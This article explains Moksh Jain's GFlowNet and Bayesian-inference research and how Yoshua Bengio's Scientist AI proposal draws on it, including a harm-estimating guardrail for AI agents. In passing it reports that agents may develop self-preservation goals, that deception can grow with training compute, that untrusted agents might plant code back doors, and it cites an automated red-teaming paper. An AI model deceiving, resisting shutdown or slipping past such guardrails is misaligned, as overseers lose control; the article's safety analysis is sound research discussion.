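# Moksh Jain's place in Yoshua Bengio's probabilistic-inference program for safer AI

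## Moksh Jain, Yoshua Bengio and the Scientist AI proposal

Moksh Jain is a machine-learning researcher at Mila, the artificial intelligence institute in Montreal, and a doctoral student of Yoshua Bengio at the Université de Montréal. Jain works on probabilistic inference, training neural networks to sample from probability distributions that nobody can compute exactly, such as the distribution over all the explanations that might fit a set of data. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has focused much of his attention since 2023 on the risks of advanced AI. His main technical answer is the Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system would have to compare a vast number of explanations, and Jain tries to make that kind of computation practical. Jain did not write the Scientist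 AI papers, and the safety claims in them are Bengio's and his co-authors'.

### Jain's career

Jain studied at the National Institute of Technology Karnataka in Surathkal, India, and did bachelor's thesis work at Microsoft Research on machine learning for devices with few resources. Jain also spent a year at Microsoft Turing, compressing large language models for use in Bing and Office. Jain's earliest listed publications, neither of them about Bayesian inference, are a 2019 workshop paper with Sowmya Kamath on more stable training for an information-retrieval model and a 2020 paper on detecting anomalies.

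Jain changed subjects with a visit to Mila before graduate school, which Jain's homepage describes as work with Bengio on uncertainty estimation and drug discovery. The two topics are related because a laboratory can make and test only a small share of the molecules that a model suggests, so it wants a varied batch and wants to know which of the model's predictions are uncertain. Jain then joined Mila as Bengio's doctoral student and, during the doctorate, interned with Jason Hartford at Valence Labs, a research group inside the drug company Recursion, designing gene-knockout experiments.

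In May 2026 the homepage still described Jain as a doctoral student under Bengio, with a research internship at Basis. It listed Jain's interests as algorithms for probabilistic inference in large structured spaces, using foundation models (large pretrained networks) as priors for reasoning and decisions under uncertainty, efficient experimental design, and AI systems that speed up scientific discovery. Mila's directory still had a page for Jain at the end of October 2026, but it gave no position, so the May description remains the latest.

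The newer papers on Mila's *Moksh Jain* profile range widely. One searches about 14 million possible compositions for a battery material. Another compares ways of estimating a reinforcement learning penalty used to keep a language model close to its starting point.

### Inferring rain from wet grass

The vocabulary of the field is small, and one wet lawn is enough to explain it. Someone looks out in the morning and sees wet grass. It may have rained, or a sprinkler may have run, or there may have been neither and the water is dew. The *prior* is the probability that each hypothesis has before anyone looks at the data. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data if a given hypothesis is true: rain almost always leaves the grass wet, while a dry night seldom does. Multiplying the two, and then rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis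 after seeing the data. With some invented numbers, and assuming that only one of the three can have happened:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of wet grass | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Sprinkler | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Neither (dew) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 0.45, and dividing each by 0.45 gives the last column. The probability of rain rises from 30% to 60%.

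Often we care less about which hypothesis is true than about some further question, such as whether the road outside is wet too. Suppose the road is wet with probability 0.95 after rain, 0.05 after the sprinkler and 0.15 after dew. The *posterior predictive* averages these probabilities, weighting each by the posterior of its hypothesis: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.61. A person who had settled on rain as the best explanation would have said 0.95. This difference is a large part of why Bayesian methods interest Bengio. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, a system that picks one explanation may miss the danger, while a system that averages over both will still report a substantial risk.

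The sum is easy to compute for three hypotheses. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use the same lawn to show how quickly it becomes impractical. Reasoning from rain to wet grass follows the direction of cause and effect and is simple. Reasoning backward from the grass to the rain requires considering every other cause, including snow, sleet and their combinations, and every circumstance that the question leaves out, such as whether someone turned on the sprinkler. The number of cases grows exponentially, and for theories about chemistry or human behavior, no computer could go through them all.

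One older way around the problem, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves step by step through the hypotheses and visits the probable ones more often. It can be very slow, especially when the probable hypotheses lie in separate clusters with little in between. In *amortized inference*, a developer trains a neural network once, which takes a lot of computation, and the network can then answer many inference questions quickly. For the lawn, the developer would simulate a great many nights and train a network on them, and the network would then give an immediate estimate for any garden. The answers are approximate, and their accuracy has to be assessed separately. Most of Jain's work with Bengio is on amortized inference.

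### The Scientist AI

The 2025 design has two components. A *world model* proposes theories about causes and effects, written in ordinary or formal language, and gives each a weight that should match its posterior probability. The prior favors short theories, halving with each extra bit of description. An *inference machine* takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability of that answer averaged over the theories, which is again the posterior predictive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reworks the design and renames its parts. A Predictor supplies the probabilities, either immediately or after an Explainer has suggested intermediate statements relevant to the question. In the paper's example, a good proof sketch may let the Predictor judge a conjecture more confidently than it would from the axioms alone. Both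 versions output a probability, and the training is meant to give the system no stake in what happens after someone reads it.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed three uses for Scientist AI. Scientists could use it to propose theories and pick the experiments most likely to decide between them. It could also serve as a guardrail for an AI agent, estimating the harm a proposed action would do and blocking the action if the estimate is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent proposing to install a software patch. Finally, it could help in building safer superintelligent AI and in finding out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent at all. Bengio and his co-authors would rather not put that question to an untrusted agent, because it might answer with code containing hidden back doors.

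### Bengio's route to the proposal, and LawZero

In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. That May, in a blog post titled *AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?*, he sketched systems that would build theories and answer questions but would not act in the world. He already had a candidate for the mathematics behind such systems, generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which he described that year in a talk titled *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*. These networks learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a score. If the score is the prior times the likelihood, they produce hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability. Mila researchers, including Jain, had been developing GFlowNets since 2021, mainly for work on molecules and other scientific problems.

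In the February 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argued at length that leading companies are racing to build general-purpose agents, and that the two main ways of training them, imitating people and maximizing reward, can both produce unintended goals, including self-preservation. They therefore proposed building AI that is intelligent but has no goals. Bengio has since put the idea more simply, telling Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety".

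To build the system, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025. The slides for his October 2025 talk, *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025), list him as co-president and scientific director of LawZero and founder and scientific advisor of Mila. The 2026 paper acknowledges support from the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Futures, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, among others.

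LawZero was still at the research stage in late 2026. The November copy of its *Research* page describes a "multi-step pathway" and what LawZero expects the Scientist AI to do for the oversight of agents and for science, but announces no finished Scientist AI. The papers on the page include a non-technical overview of the design and a study which found that open language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when someone has disturbed their internal activations. The 2026 paper sets requirements for the step that turns raw text into usable evidence but gives no completed algorithm for it. Bengio and colleagues also name a problem in Jain's field, the efficient approximation of the Bayesian posterior with calibrated uncertainty, as a direction for future work.

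### The public record of the connection

Apart from the doctorate itself, the firmest link between Jain and Bengio is a run of joint papers. Two of the earliest, which head the online bibliography *Probabilistic inference with GFlowNets*, have five authors each, so neither man is a distant name in a long list. In order of publication, the main ones are these:

- **2021.** *Flow Network Based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, with Emmanuel Bengio as first author and Jain as second, introduced the GFlowNet and tried it on the design of molecules.
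- **2022.** *Trajectory Balance* gave GFlowNets a training objective that copes better with long sequences of steps. *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets*, with Jain as first author, used them to propose varied batches of candidates such as antimicrobial peptides.
- **2023.** *DEUP* dealt with estimating how much of a model's error comes from lack of knowledge. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, again with Jain first, set out a program for using the networks throughout the cycle of hypothesis and experiment. *Multi-Objective GFlowNets* and *GFlowNet-EM* extended the method to competing objectives and to hidden variables. Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues, in *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability*, worked on training from fragments of a sequence.
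- **2024.** *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* treated a chain of reasoning as something to infer, and a companion paper did similar work for diffusion models, the networks behind most image generators.
- **2025.** *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming and Safety Tuning* trained a network to find many different prompts that draw harmful answers from a language model.

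The 2025 Scientist AI paper cites at least seven of these papers, most of them in support of a specific part of the proposal. Bengio and colleagues cite the 2021 paper and the 2023 program for the inference machinery, the peptide paper for the choice of informative experiments, the 2024 language-model paper for explanations produced while the system is answering, and the red-teaming paper for a guardrail that developers could build soon from existing models. They say only that the machinery "could build on" GFlowNets, and they name other families of methods with similar properties. The design needs a good approximation to the posterior, and Jain's methods are one candidate for providing it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), an outside assessment, likewise calls GFlowNet objectives a potential implementation.

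Jain and Bengio also both spoke at a GFlowNet workshop in Montreal, where Bengio made the introductory remarks and Jain gave a technical talk on "Parameterization and Conditioning". Conditioning means giving a network an extra input so that one trained network can serve a family of scores. The workshop appears to be the one described in Mila's *GFlowNets* report, the first on the subject, which brought about 100 researchers from several disciplines to the institute from November 8 to 10, 2023.

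Bengio is the only person named in the programs for two talks on the Scientist AI at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025, *A Safety Argument for the Scientist AI* on the 2nd and *Technical safeguards from epistemically cautious AI* on the 7th. Jain is not an author of the 2025 Scientist AI paper or the 2026 one. Jain is also not among the people thanked for comments in the 2026 paper, though Eric Elmoznino, a co-author of the 2024 language-model paper, is.

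A search for Jain's name found no thesis, position at LawZero, joint talk with Bengio on the Scientist AI, or post by Jain about AI risk, though it could have missed an interview or podcast. Jain's homepage lists no posts, and the aims stated on it are scientific discovery and better reasoning under uncertainty. The red-teaming paper comes closest to a public statement on safety. Its abstract calls the search for harmful prompts "a critical step" toward the responsible deployment of language models. Many researchers who give no thought to superintelligence would agree, so this is not evidence that Jain either shares or rejects Bengio's views on loss of control.

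## Sampling hypotheses in proportion to their probability

The GFlowNet, the subject of most of Jain's joint papers with Bengio, produces each object with a probability proportional to a score called the *reward*. The Scientist AI's world model needs a sampler like this because it would have to weigh more theories than anyone could list.

### Building an object by actions

A GFlowNet starts from an empty object and adds one piece at a time until it takes an "exit" action. The object may be a molecule made of fragments, a sentence made of words or a causal diagram made of arrows. Each partly built object is a *state*, and the path from the empty object to the finished one is a *trajectory*. The *forward policy*, normally a neural network, takes a state as input and gives a probability for each possible next action. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*,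 point out that these actions are internal steps in a sampler's computation and change nothing in an outside environment. In the basic method, the reward comes only when the object is complete.

Several trajectories can end in the same object, which makes it harder to sample objects in proportion to their reward. Suppose a molecule can be a ring (reward 3), a chain (reward 1) or a ring joined to a chain (reward 2). The rewards add up to 6, so the joined molecule should appear one time in three. But it can be built in two ways, ring first or chain first, and a method that treats these as two separate objects, each with reward 2, will produce the joined molecule half the time. The number of trajectories can grow exponentially with the size of a molecule, so on real problems such a method would produce large molecules far too often.

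Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) solved this problem in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* by treating probability as water flowing through pipes. Six units enter at the empty object. Four go to the ring, where three stop and one continues to the joined molecule. Two go to the chain, where one stops and one continues to the joined molecule. The joined molecule therefore receives two units, which equals its reward. If the flow into every state equals the flow out of it, and the flow that stops at each finished object equals its reward, then choosing actions in proportion to their flow samples every object with the right probability.

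### The trajectory balance loss

To train the network, developers need a number that measures how far it is from this balance. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, a paper that Jain co-wrote, proposed one that covers a whole trajectory at once:

Loss(τ) = (log Z + Σ log P_F − log R(x) − Σ log P_B)²

- τ is the trajectory, and x is the finished object at its end.
- Z is a single number that the network learns. Its correct value is the sum of the rewards of all possible objects.
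- P_F is the forward policy's probability for a step. Adding the logarithms over all the steps gives the log-probability of the whole trajectory.
- R(x) is the reward of the finished object.
- P_B is the *backward policy*, which runs the construction in reverse. For each state, it gives the probability of each state that could have come just before it.

The route that starts with the ring and then adds the chain has a forward probability of 4/6 × 1/4 = 1/6, and multiplying by Z = 6 gives 1. The reward is 2 and the backward policy gives each of the two routes a probability of 1/2, so multiplying the reward by the backward probability also gives 1. The loss is zero because the two sides match. When only one route leads to each object, as when a model writes text from left to right, every P_B equals 1 and the last term disappears.

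Each training step samples a trajectory, computes its loss and adjusts the network to reduce it. Whitammer and colleagues proved that if the loss is zero on every complete trajectory, the network samples each object with probability exactly R(x)/Z. Developers can draw trajectories from any source, including one designed to try unusual actions, without correcting for its difference from the network's current policy. The guarantee holds only if the source can produce every trajectory.

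Earlier losses checked the balance one state or one step at a time, so a high reward found at the end of a long trajectory took many updates to affect the early steps. In a test on designing antimicrobial peptides, Whitammer and colleagues compared the 100 best sequences from each method. Trajectory balance raised the average reward from 0.78 to 0.85, and the average number of edits separating two sequences from 12.6 to 18.4. However, its updates may be noisier, because each one depends on a whole sampled path.

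### Matching a reward and maximizing it

Standard reinforcement learning looks for the actions that earn the most reward, so with the rewards above, it would always build the ring if it fully succeeded. A GFlowNet would build the ring half the time, the joined molecule a third of the time and the chain a sixth of the time. This variety is useful when the reward is only a rough estimate of what people want, since the top object may score highest because of an error in the estimate.

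The training methods are closer than this contrast suggests. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) reviews results showing that GFlowNet training is essentially reinforcement learning with a term that rewards randomness, and that trajectory balance is a variation on an existing algorithm of that kind. A GFlowNet is therefore distinguished by its target, which developers can easily change. Raising the reward to a higher power makes the network concentrate more on the best objects and behave more like a maximizer.

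The 2021 paper tested the method on drug-like molecules. The GFlowNet built each molecule by joining blocks from a fixed vocabulary, choosing among about 100 to 2,000 actions at each step, in a space of up to 10^16 states. The reward was a second network's prediction of how strongly the molecule would bind to soluble epoxide hydrolase, a protein with a role in heart and respiratory disease. That network was trained on 300,000 molecules that docking software had scored, mostly between 0 and 10. During training, the GFlowNet followed its own policy 95% of the time and otherwise chose actions at random.

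In its best run, Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues' GFlowNet found 2,339 different molecules with a score above 8. The scoring network's training data contained only 233 such molecules, 39 of which the GFlowNet also found. The GFlowNet's top 1,000 molecules were more varied than those from other methods. Their average similarity on a standard chemical measure was 0.44, compared with 0.62 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and 0.59 for MARS, a method based on Markov chain Monte Carlo. The GFlowNet's molecules with scores above 8 had more than 1,500 distinct molecular skeletons, while those from MARS had fewer than 100.

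Jain ran the follow-up, which imitated a laboratory working in rounds. It began with 2,000 scored molecules. In each round the GFlowNet proposed 200 more, the docking software scored them, and Jain's program updated the predictor. By the last round the average similarity was 0.54 for the GFlowNet and 0.64 for MARS, and the GFlowNet's molecules also had better docking scores.

These results are good evidence that a GFlowNet can find many different high-scoring objects, but weaker evidence that it gives each object the right probability, which nobody could check directly in so large a space. They also provide little evidence that the molecules would be useful as medicines, because the scores were predictions and the experiment ignored toxicity and ease of manufacture, as the authors acknowledged. *Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors* (2026)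 still uses the scoring network as a benchmark for a GFlowNet that builds molecules through steps of chemical synthesis.

### From rewards to posteriors

The same loss can be used for objects other than molecules. In the 2023 paper, Jain and colleagues let the object be a hypothesis and set its reward to its prior times its likelihood. Both factors are often easy to compute for a single hypothesis, but adding up their products over all hypotheses is hard. This sum is the Z that the network learns to estimate, and it was 0.45 in the wet-grass example. After successful training, the network draws each hypothesis from the posterior in one short trajectory. Bengio added in the 2023 workshop talk that the training also teaches a network to sum over parts of the distribution, so it can learn to give posterior predictive answers directly.

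Jain and colleagues give a simple example of why this matters. If two quantities, A and B, rise and fall together, researchers generally cannot tell from observation alone whether A causes B or B causes A. Many standard methods return only one of the two possible causal diagrams, although the two have quite different consequences for anyone who wants to intervene. A posterior sampler would produce both. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) describes a GFlowNet that samples causal diagrams in this way and compares favorably with older methods.

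Markov chain Monte Carlo has the same aim, but because it moves in small steps, it can take exponentially long to cross from one mode to another. The 2021 paper tested this on a four-dimensional grid with 16 modes near its corners, small enough to compute the correct probabilities. Lowering the reward between the modes made the Monte Carlo method take much longer to reach them all, but slowed the GFlowNet only slightly.

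A GFlowNet has an advantage here because a neural network can generalize. If three modes lie at three corners of a square, the network may assign a high probability to the fourth corner before sampling it. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues concede that if the modes follow no pattern, training a GFlowNet would be as intractable as running the Monte Carlo chain. Bengio said in the talk that GFlowNets avoid the problem of moving between modes but need an exploratory training policy to discover them.

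### When training misses a hypothesis

An example with three hypotheses shows what happens if exploration fails. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood gives 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, which add up to 0.10.

| Hypothesis | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Maximizer | GFlowNet that never tried C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

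A maximizer returns A every time. A well-trained GFlowNet returns all three hypotheses in the right proportions. (If its developers raised the reward to the fourth power, as the 2021 paper did in one test with molecules, A would take 94% of the probability and C less than 0.1%. That may suit a search for good drugs, but it ruins a posterior.)

Now suppose that training never tries C. The network can learn Z = 0.09 and assign probabilities of 2/3 to A and 1/3 to B. Since 0.09 × 2/3 = 0.06 and 0.09 × 1/3 = 0.03, the loss is zero on both hypotheses that training tried. The learned Z is too low, but the developers cannot know this without C. If C is the only hypothesis under which some action does harm, the estimated chance of harm falls from 10% to zero.

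Real networks seldom give a hypothesis a probability of exactly zero, but they can still make it too improbable to find in practice. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) explains that the expected number of attempts needed to reach a neglected mode grows exponentially with the number of improbable steps on the way to it. If a hypothesis needs ten steps and the policy gives each a probability of one in ten, the network will produce it about once in ten billion attempts. Meanwhile, the loss can look as if training has finished. The paper states that "every policy will miss some modes" and proposes training a group of networks that miss different ones. Starting several networks from different random settings is not enough, since they may all settle on the same modes.

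The usual remedy, adding random actions, does not always work. In an example from *Avoid What You Know* (2026), a network trained this way keeps sampling a region it has already learned well and misrepresents other regions of high probability. Language models also sample too narrowly. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) reports that GFlowNet-trained models tend to produce texts with nearly identical openings, or texts that are systematically too short or too long, and traces this partly to repeated training on a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

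A sampler can fail even when it explores well, because its network cannot tell some choices apart. da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou (2026), in *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference*, describe a task in which a network adds a last edge to a graph and can finish with either of two results. A common type of graph network cannot distinguish the two possible edges, so it always gives them equal probability. If the right probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the sampler gives 0.5 and 0.5 however long it trains. They solve this by letting the policy depend on the whole path and not only on the current state, which allowed the sampler to match any pair of probabilities in the task.

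Training can also take a lot of computation, since each update may require simulating a long trajectory with many passes through the network. *Particle GFlowNets* (da Silva, Mesquita and Lahlou, 2026) reduces this computation by keeping a set of finished objects and changing them a little at a time, which sped up training considerably in large spaces. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) notes that the mathematical guarantee describes an exact optimum, while practical training uses networks of limited capacity. This distinction applies to all of this work.

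### The convergence claim in the Scientist AI paper

In the 2025 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues make that exact optimum part of their case for safety. They argue that the training objective of GFlowNets and related methods has only one best solution, the correct conditional probability, so more computation should bring the answers closer to it. For current language models, by contrast, they cite evidence that deceptive behavior can increase with more training computation. They also expect GFlowNets and related methods to depend less on data. A network that imitates human answers can be only as accurate as its examples allow, whereas a GFlowNet can generate its own hypotheses and check them against the reward for as long as the developers can pay for the computation.

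The network would converge to the posterior, which depends on the chosen prior and the available data, and a posterior can still favor a false theory if the evidence is thin. The objective determines the probabilities uniquely, but different networks can compute them. In the ring-and-chain example, changing the backward policy gives a different forward policy that samples the same molecules at the same rates. Bengio and colleagues note that even the probabilities are not unique if a question assumes something that has zero probability, because the conditional probability is then zero divided by zero and every answer satisfies the objective equally well. They would avoid this by making sure that questions are consistent.

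Even the reward may be an approximation. To score a broad theory, the system must estimate how probable the theory makes the data, and Bengio and colleagues expect the inference machine to make this estimate itself. When the consequences of a theory take a lot of computation to work out, the machine will tend to underestimate the theory's likelihood. The researchers see this as a benefit, since for large molecules the system would rely on workable chemical approximations instead of quantum equations it cannot solve. Because the likelihood is estimated, a loss of zero with any realistic amount of computation would show only that the sampler matches an estimated posterior.

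The largest gap between the theorem and practice is that the system can miss a mode. Bengio and colleagues compare training to a visually impaired person with an altimeter trying to find every mountain in the world. Analogy and luck will help, but the person could be certain of finding them all only by visiting every spot. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, so that it at least doesn't overlook those. This is sensible, but it doesn't help the system find a correct theory that nobody has thought of. They consider small errors around a mode the system has found easier to deal with, because established methods can put confidence intervals around its estimates.

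Whether more computation helps therefore depends on how developers use it. In the three-hypothesis case, any amount of further training on A and B would leave the answer at 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The theorem guarantees the right answer only if training eventually covers every possibility, which may take impractically long. A larger network of the same type would not help the graph sampler that cannot distinguish two edges. The convergence claim gives developers a well-defined target, which many training methods do not, but they cannot tell from the loss alone how far they are from it.

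Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have tried these inference methods only on theories about particular domains, with descriptions short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to generate. They write that it "remains to be shown" how the methods can scale further. Newer results suggest that much work remains. On DNA sequences eight letters long, of which there are only 65,536, da Silva and colleagues' improved sampler still put about 13% of the probability in the wrong place on average, down from about 17% with the standard design.

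## Uncertainty, experiments and the estimation of harm

Suppose a model predicts that a molecule will bind strongly to a protein, but a laboratory test measures weak binding. The model's training data may have contained nothing similar. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, and testing more such molecules would reduce it. Or the test may be noisy, giving different readings for the same molecule. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which more data would not remove. Or the chemists may know the quantum equations that govern the molecule but lack the computing power to solve them. In the 2025 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues call error that more computation would reduce *computational uncertainty*. The sampler that never tried hypothesis C during training had this problem, since the data gave C a probability of 10%.

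### Estimating a model's errors

Two of Jain's papers with Bengio deal with measuring epistemic uncertainty. The usual method is to train several networks on the same data and see how much their predictions differ. However, the networks may all agree and all be wrong, for example because they share a design that cannot represent the true pattern. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, proposed predicting the error directly. They train a second network to estimate how large the first network's errors will be on new examples, and then subtract the noise:

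epistemic uncertainty = predicted error − noise

If the expected squared error for a molecule is 9, and repeated tests of that molecule have a variance of 4, the remaining 5 is error that more data or a better model could remove. If nobody can estimate the noise, developers can treat the whole predicted error as a cautious upper estimate of the removable part. A laboratory that works in rounds can collect the necessary examples without extra experiments by recording the model's error on each new result before adding that result to the training data.

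Lahlou and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and then showed it photographs of house numbers. DEUP ranked the classifier's errors better than competing methods did, but still only roughly. The rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error was 0.426 for DEUP and 0.381 for an ensemble of separately trained networks, where 1 is a perfect ranking. On the easier task of telling the house numbers from the familiar images, both methods scored 0.933, where 0.5 is chance.

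*GFlowOut* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a GFlowNet to sample from a posterior over dropout masks. Dropout switches off some of a network's units at random, and a *mask* is the pattern of units switched off. Each mask gives a slightly different network, so developers can run one trained network with many masks and average the predictions. GFlowOut learns which masks to use and builds each mask layer by layer. The reward is the mask's prior probability times the probability that the masked network gives to the correct label. New images come without labels, so another network learns to choose masks from the image alone.

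On the same house-number task, GFlowOut scored 0.955 and an ensemble 0.935. When the familiar images came from CIFAR-100, the ensemble was slightly ahead, 0.842 to 0.839. A simpler version of GFlowOut that used the same distribution of masks for every image scored 0.781 on the CIFAR-10 task, worse than ordinary dropout at 0.882. Liu and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care, training on 4,500 patients from one hospital and testing on 4,018 from another. GFlowOut beat the best of the other dropout methods by 0.536 to 0.528 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The gains are modest and depend on how developers apply the sampler.

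Bengio and colleagues note that most earlier work combining Bayesian methods with deep learning tried to represent a distribution over a network's weights, whereas the Scientist AI's posterior would cover explanations of the world. People could read an explanation and ask what it implies about an action, which they could not do with the dropout masks that GFlowOut samples. GFlowOut is therefore evidence about the sampling method, not a prototype of the world model. DEUP is closer to the part of the plan that estimates how far off the inference machine's answers may be, although Bengio and colleagues cite an introduction to a different technique, conformal prediction, for that.

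### Choosing experiments

A laboratory can use estimates of uncertainty to decide what to test next. Jain, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets*, built a loop for designing proteins and DNA:

1. Train a group of networks on the sequences already tested. Their average prediction for a new sequence is its expected score, and their disagreement is the uncertainty.
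2. Combine the two into one reward, which is high for sequences that look good and gives a bonus to those the networks disagree about.
3. Train a GFlowNet on this reward and draw a batch of candidates from it.
4. Test the batch, add the results to the data and start again.

If the reward adds the two numbers, a sequence with an expected score of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.02 gets 0.82, while one with an expected score of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.15 gets 0.85. The loop slightly favors the second because testing it would be more informative.

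The batch should also be varied, because similar candidates are likely to fail at the same stage. In the paper's example of antibiotic development, computer screening covers about a million candidates. About a thousand of these are then tested on bacteria, about ten in animals such as mice, and about one in human trials. Jain and colleagues tried the loop on three tasks, using computer models or existing measurements in place of laboratory experiments.

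| Task | Rounds and batch size | Score of the loop | Best score of another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antimicrobial peptides, up to 50 amino acids | 10 rounds of 1,000 | 0.932 | 0.938 |
| DNA that binds to human proteins, 8 letters | 1 round of 128 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Fluorescent proteins, 237 amino acids | 1 round of 128 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

On the peptides, a reinforcement learning method scored about as well as the loop but produced much less variety. The average distance between two of its best sequences was 12.1, compared with 22.3 for the loop. Without uncertainty estimates, the loop's score fell to 0.909 and the distance to 16.4. An estimate based on dropout, which takes less compute but is less accurate, gave results in between.

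The GFlowNet failed on fluorescent proteins. The available data covered only mutations of a single protein, and the networks trained on them gave high scores to sequences that hardly glow. The GFlowNet therefore sampled sequences that were more varied and more novel than any other method's, but almost useless. A method that makes limited changes to known sequences did far better. (These are corrected results, which replaced the original ones after publication.) *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* (2024) combines the two approaches by limiting how far a GFlowNet's search may move from known sequences. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) proposes also using uncertainty to guide the sampler's own training, to keep networks from getting stuck in the modes they find early.

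In the 2025 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues cite the sequence-design paper when they define an informative experiment as one whose outcome is likely to reduce uncertainty over theories. To estimate this, their system would pick a possible experiment, draw a theory from the posterior and simulate the experiment's result under that theory. After many such simulations, a network could learn to predict how informative an experiment would be, and a GFlowNet could use that prediction as its reward. A guardrail would check the experiments for danger before people ran them, and no step in this cycle would require an agent that pursues goals in the world.

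The three hypotheses from the previous section have posteriors of 0.60 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.10 for C. An experiment that reliably separates A from the other two yields 0.97 bits of information on average, and one that separates C from the other two yields 0.47. The system would choose to test A, even if C is the only hypothesis under which something terrible happens. Developers who want experiments to improve safety would have to specifically reward information about harm.

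The sequence-design paper supports the loop better than it supports this definition. Its reward favored sequences that might score well, and Jain and colleagues left better estimates of information gain to future work. They came closer to the definition in their 2023 program for scientific discovery, where they proposed estimating information gain from a posterior over causal models. Jain is also among those thanked for feedback in the acknowledgments of the 2025 Scientist AI paper.

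### From uncertainty to a guardrail

When a laboratory chooses a molecule to test, uncertainty counts in the molecule's favor, because a failed test costs little. When a guardrail judges an action that could do serious harm, uncertainty should count against the action. Bengio and colleagues' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The data usually fit several explanations, and a safety instruction usually has several reasonable interpretations.
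2. Ordinary training can put all its confidence in one explanation, because a single good one satisfies the training objective as well as several would.
3. Averaging, as in the wet-grass example, gives weight to the other plausible explanations too.
4. A guardrail that uses the average and blocks every action above a set risk will therefore stop some dangerous actions that a system with one explanation would allow.

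Suppose an agent proposes an action whose probability of harm is 0% under hypothesis A, 2% under B and 90% under C, and the guardrail blocks any action whose probability of harm is above 5%.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 0.60 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.90 | 9.6% | Block |
| Single best hypothesis, A | 1 × 0 | 0% | Allow |
| Sampler that missed C | 0.67 × 0 + 0.33 × 0.02 | 0.7% | Allow |

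The argument works if the system has found explanation C. A sampler that has missed C averages correctly over the explanations it has found, but it makes the same decision as a system with one explanation. Bengio and colleagues would use a stricter threshold when the confidence interval around an estimate is wide, but if training never produced C, the developers would have little reason to draw an interval from 0.7% to 5%.

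Limiting the risk of each action can also allow a large total risk. If an agent takes 25 actions, each with an independent 5% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm is 72%. *AI Safety* therefore treats the predictor as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

### A cautious bound on harm

Even a correct average can be far below the true risk. If C is true, the action has a 90% chance of doing harm, but a guardrail with a 10% threshold would still allow it based on the average. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an estimate that is unlikely to be too low. They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories, all equally compatible with the data, one of which is correct. If the member with the correct theory is in the minority, a vote may approve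 a harmful action. Using the highest of the members' estimates of harm would be safe, but real theories are not equally plausible, so the method has to leave out the very implausible ones.

Bengio and colleagues' simpler rule multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts and picks the theory with the largest product. The products here are 0 for A, 0.006 for B and 0.09 for C, so the guardrail would use C's estimate of 90%. They proved that, after enough data, this estimate will be at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof requires independent observations from a fixed source and a prior that gives the true theory some probability. It does not establish how much data is enough.

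The data an agent collects are rarely independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees later. For this case, the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it, then uses the highest harm estimate among those it keeps. Theory C has 10% of the combined total, so the guardrail keeps it if α is 5%, giving an estimate of 90%, and drops it if α is 20%, giving 2%.

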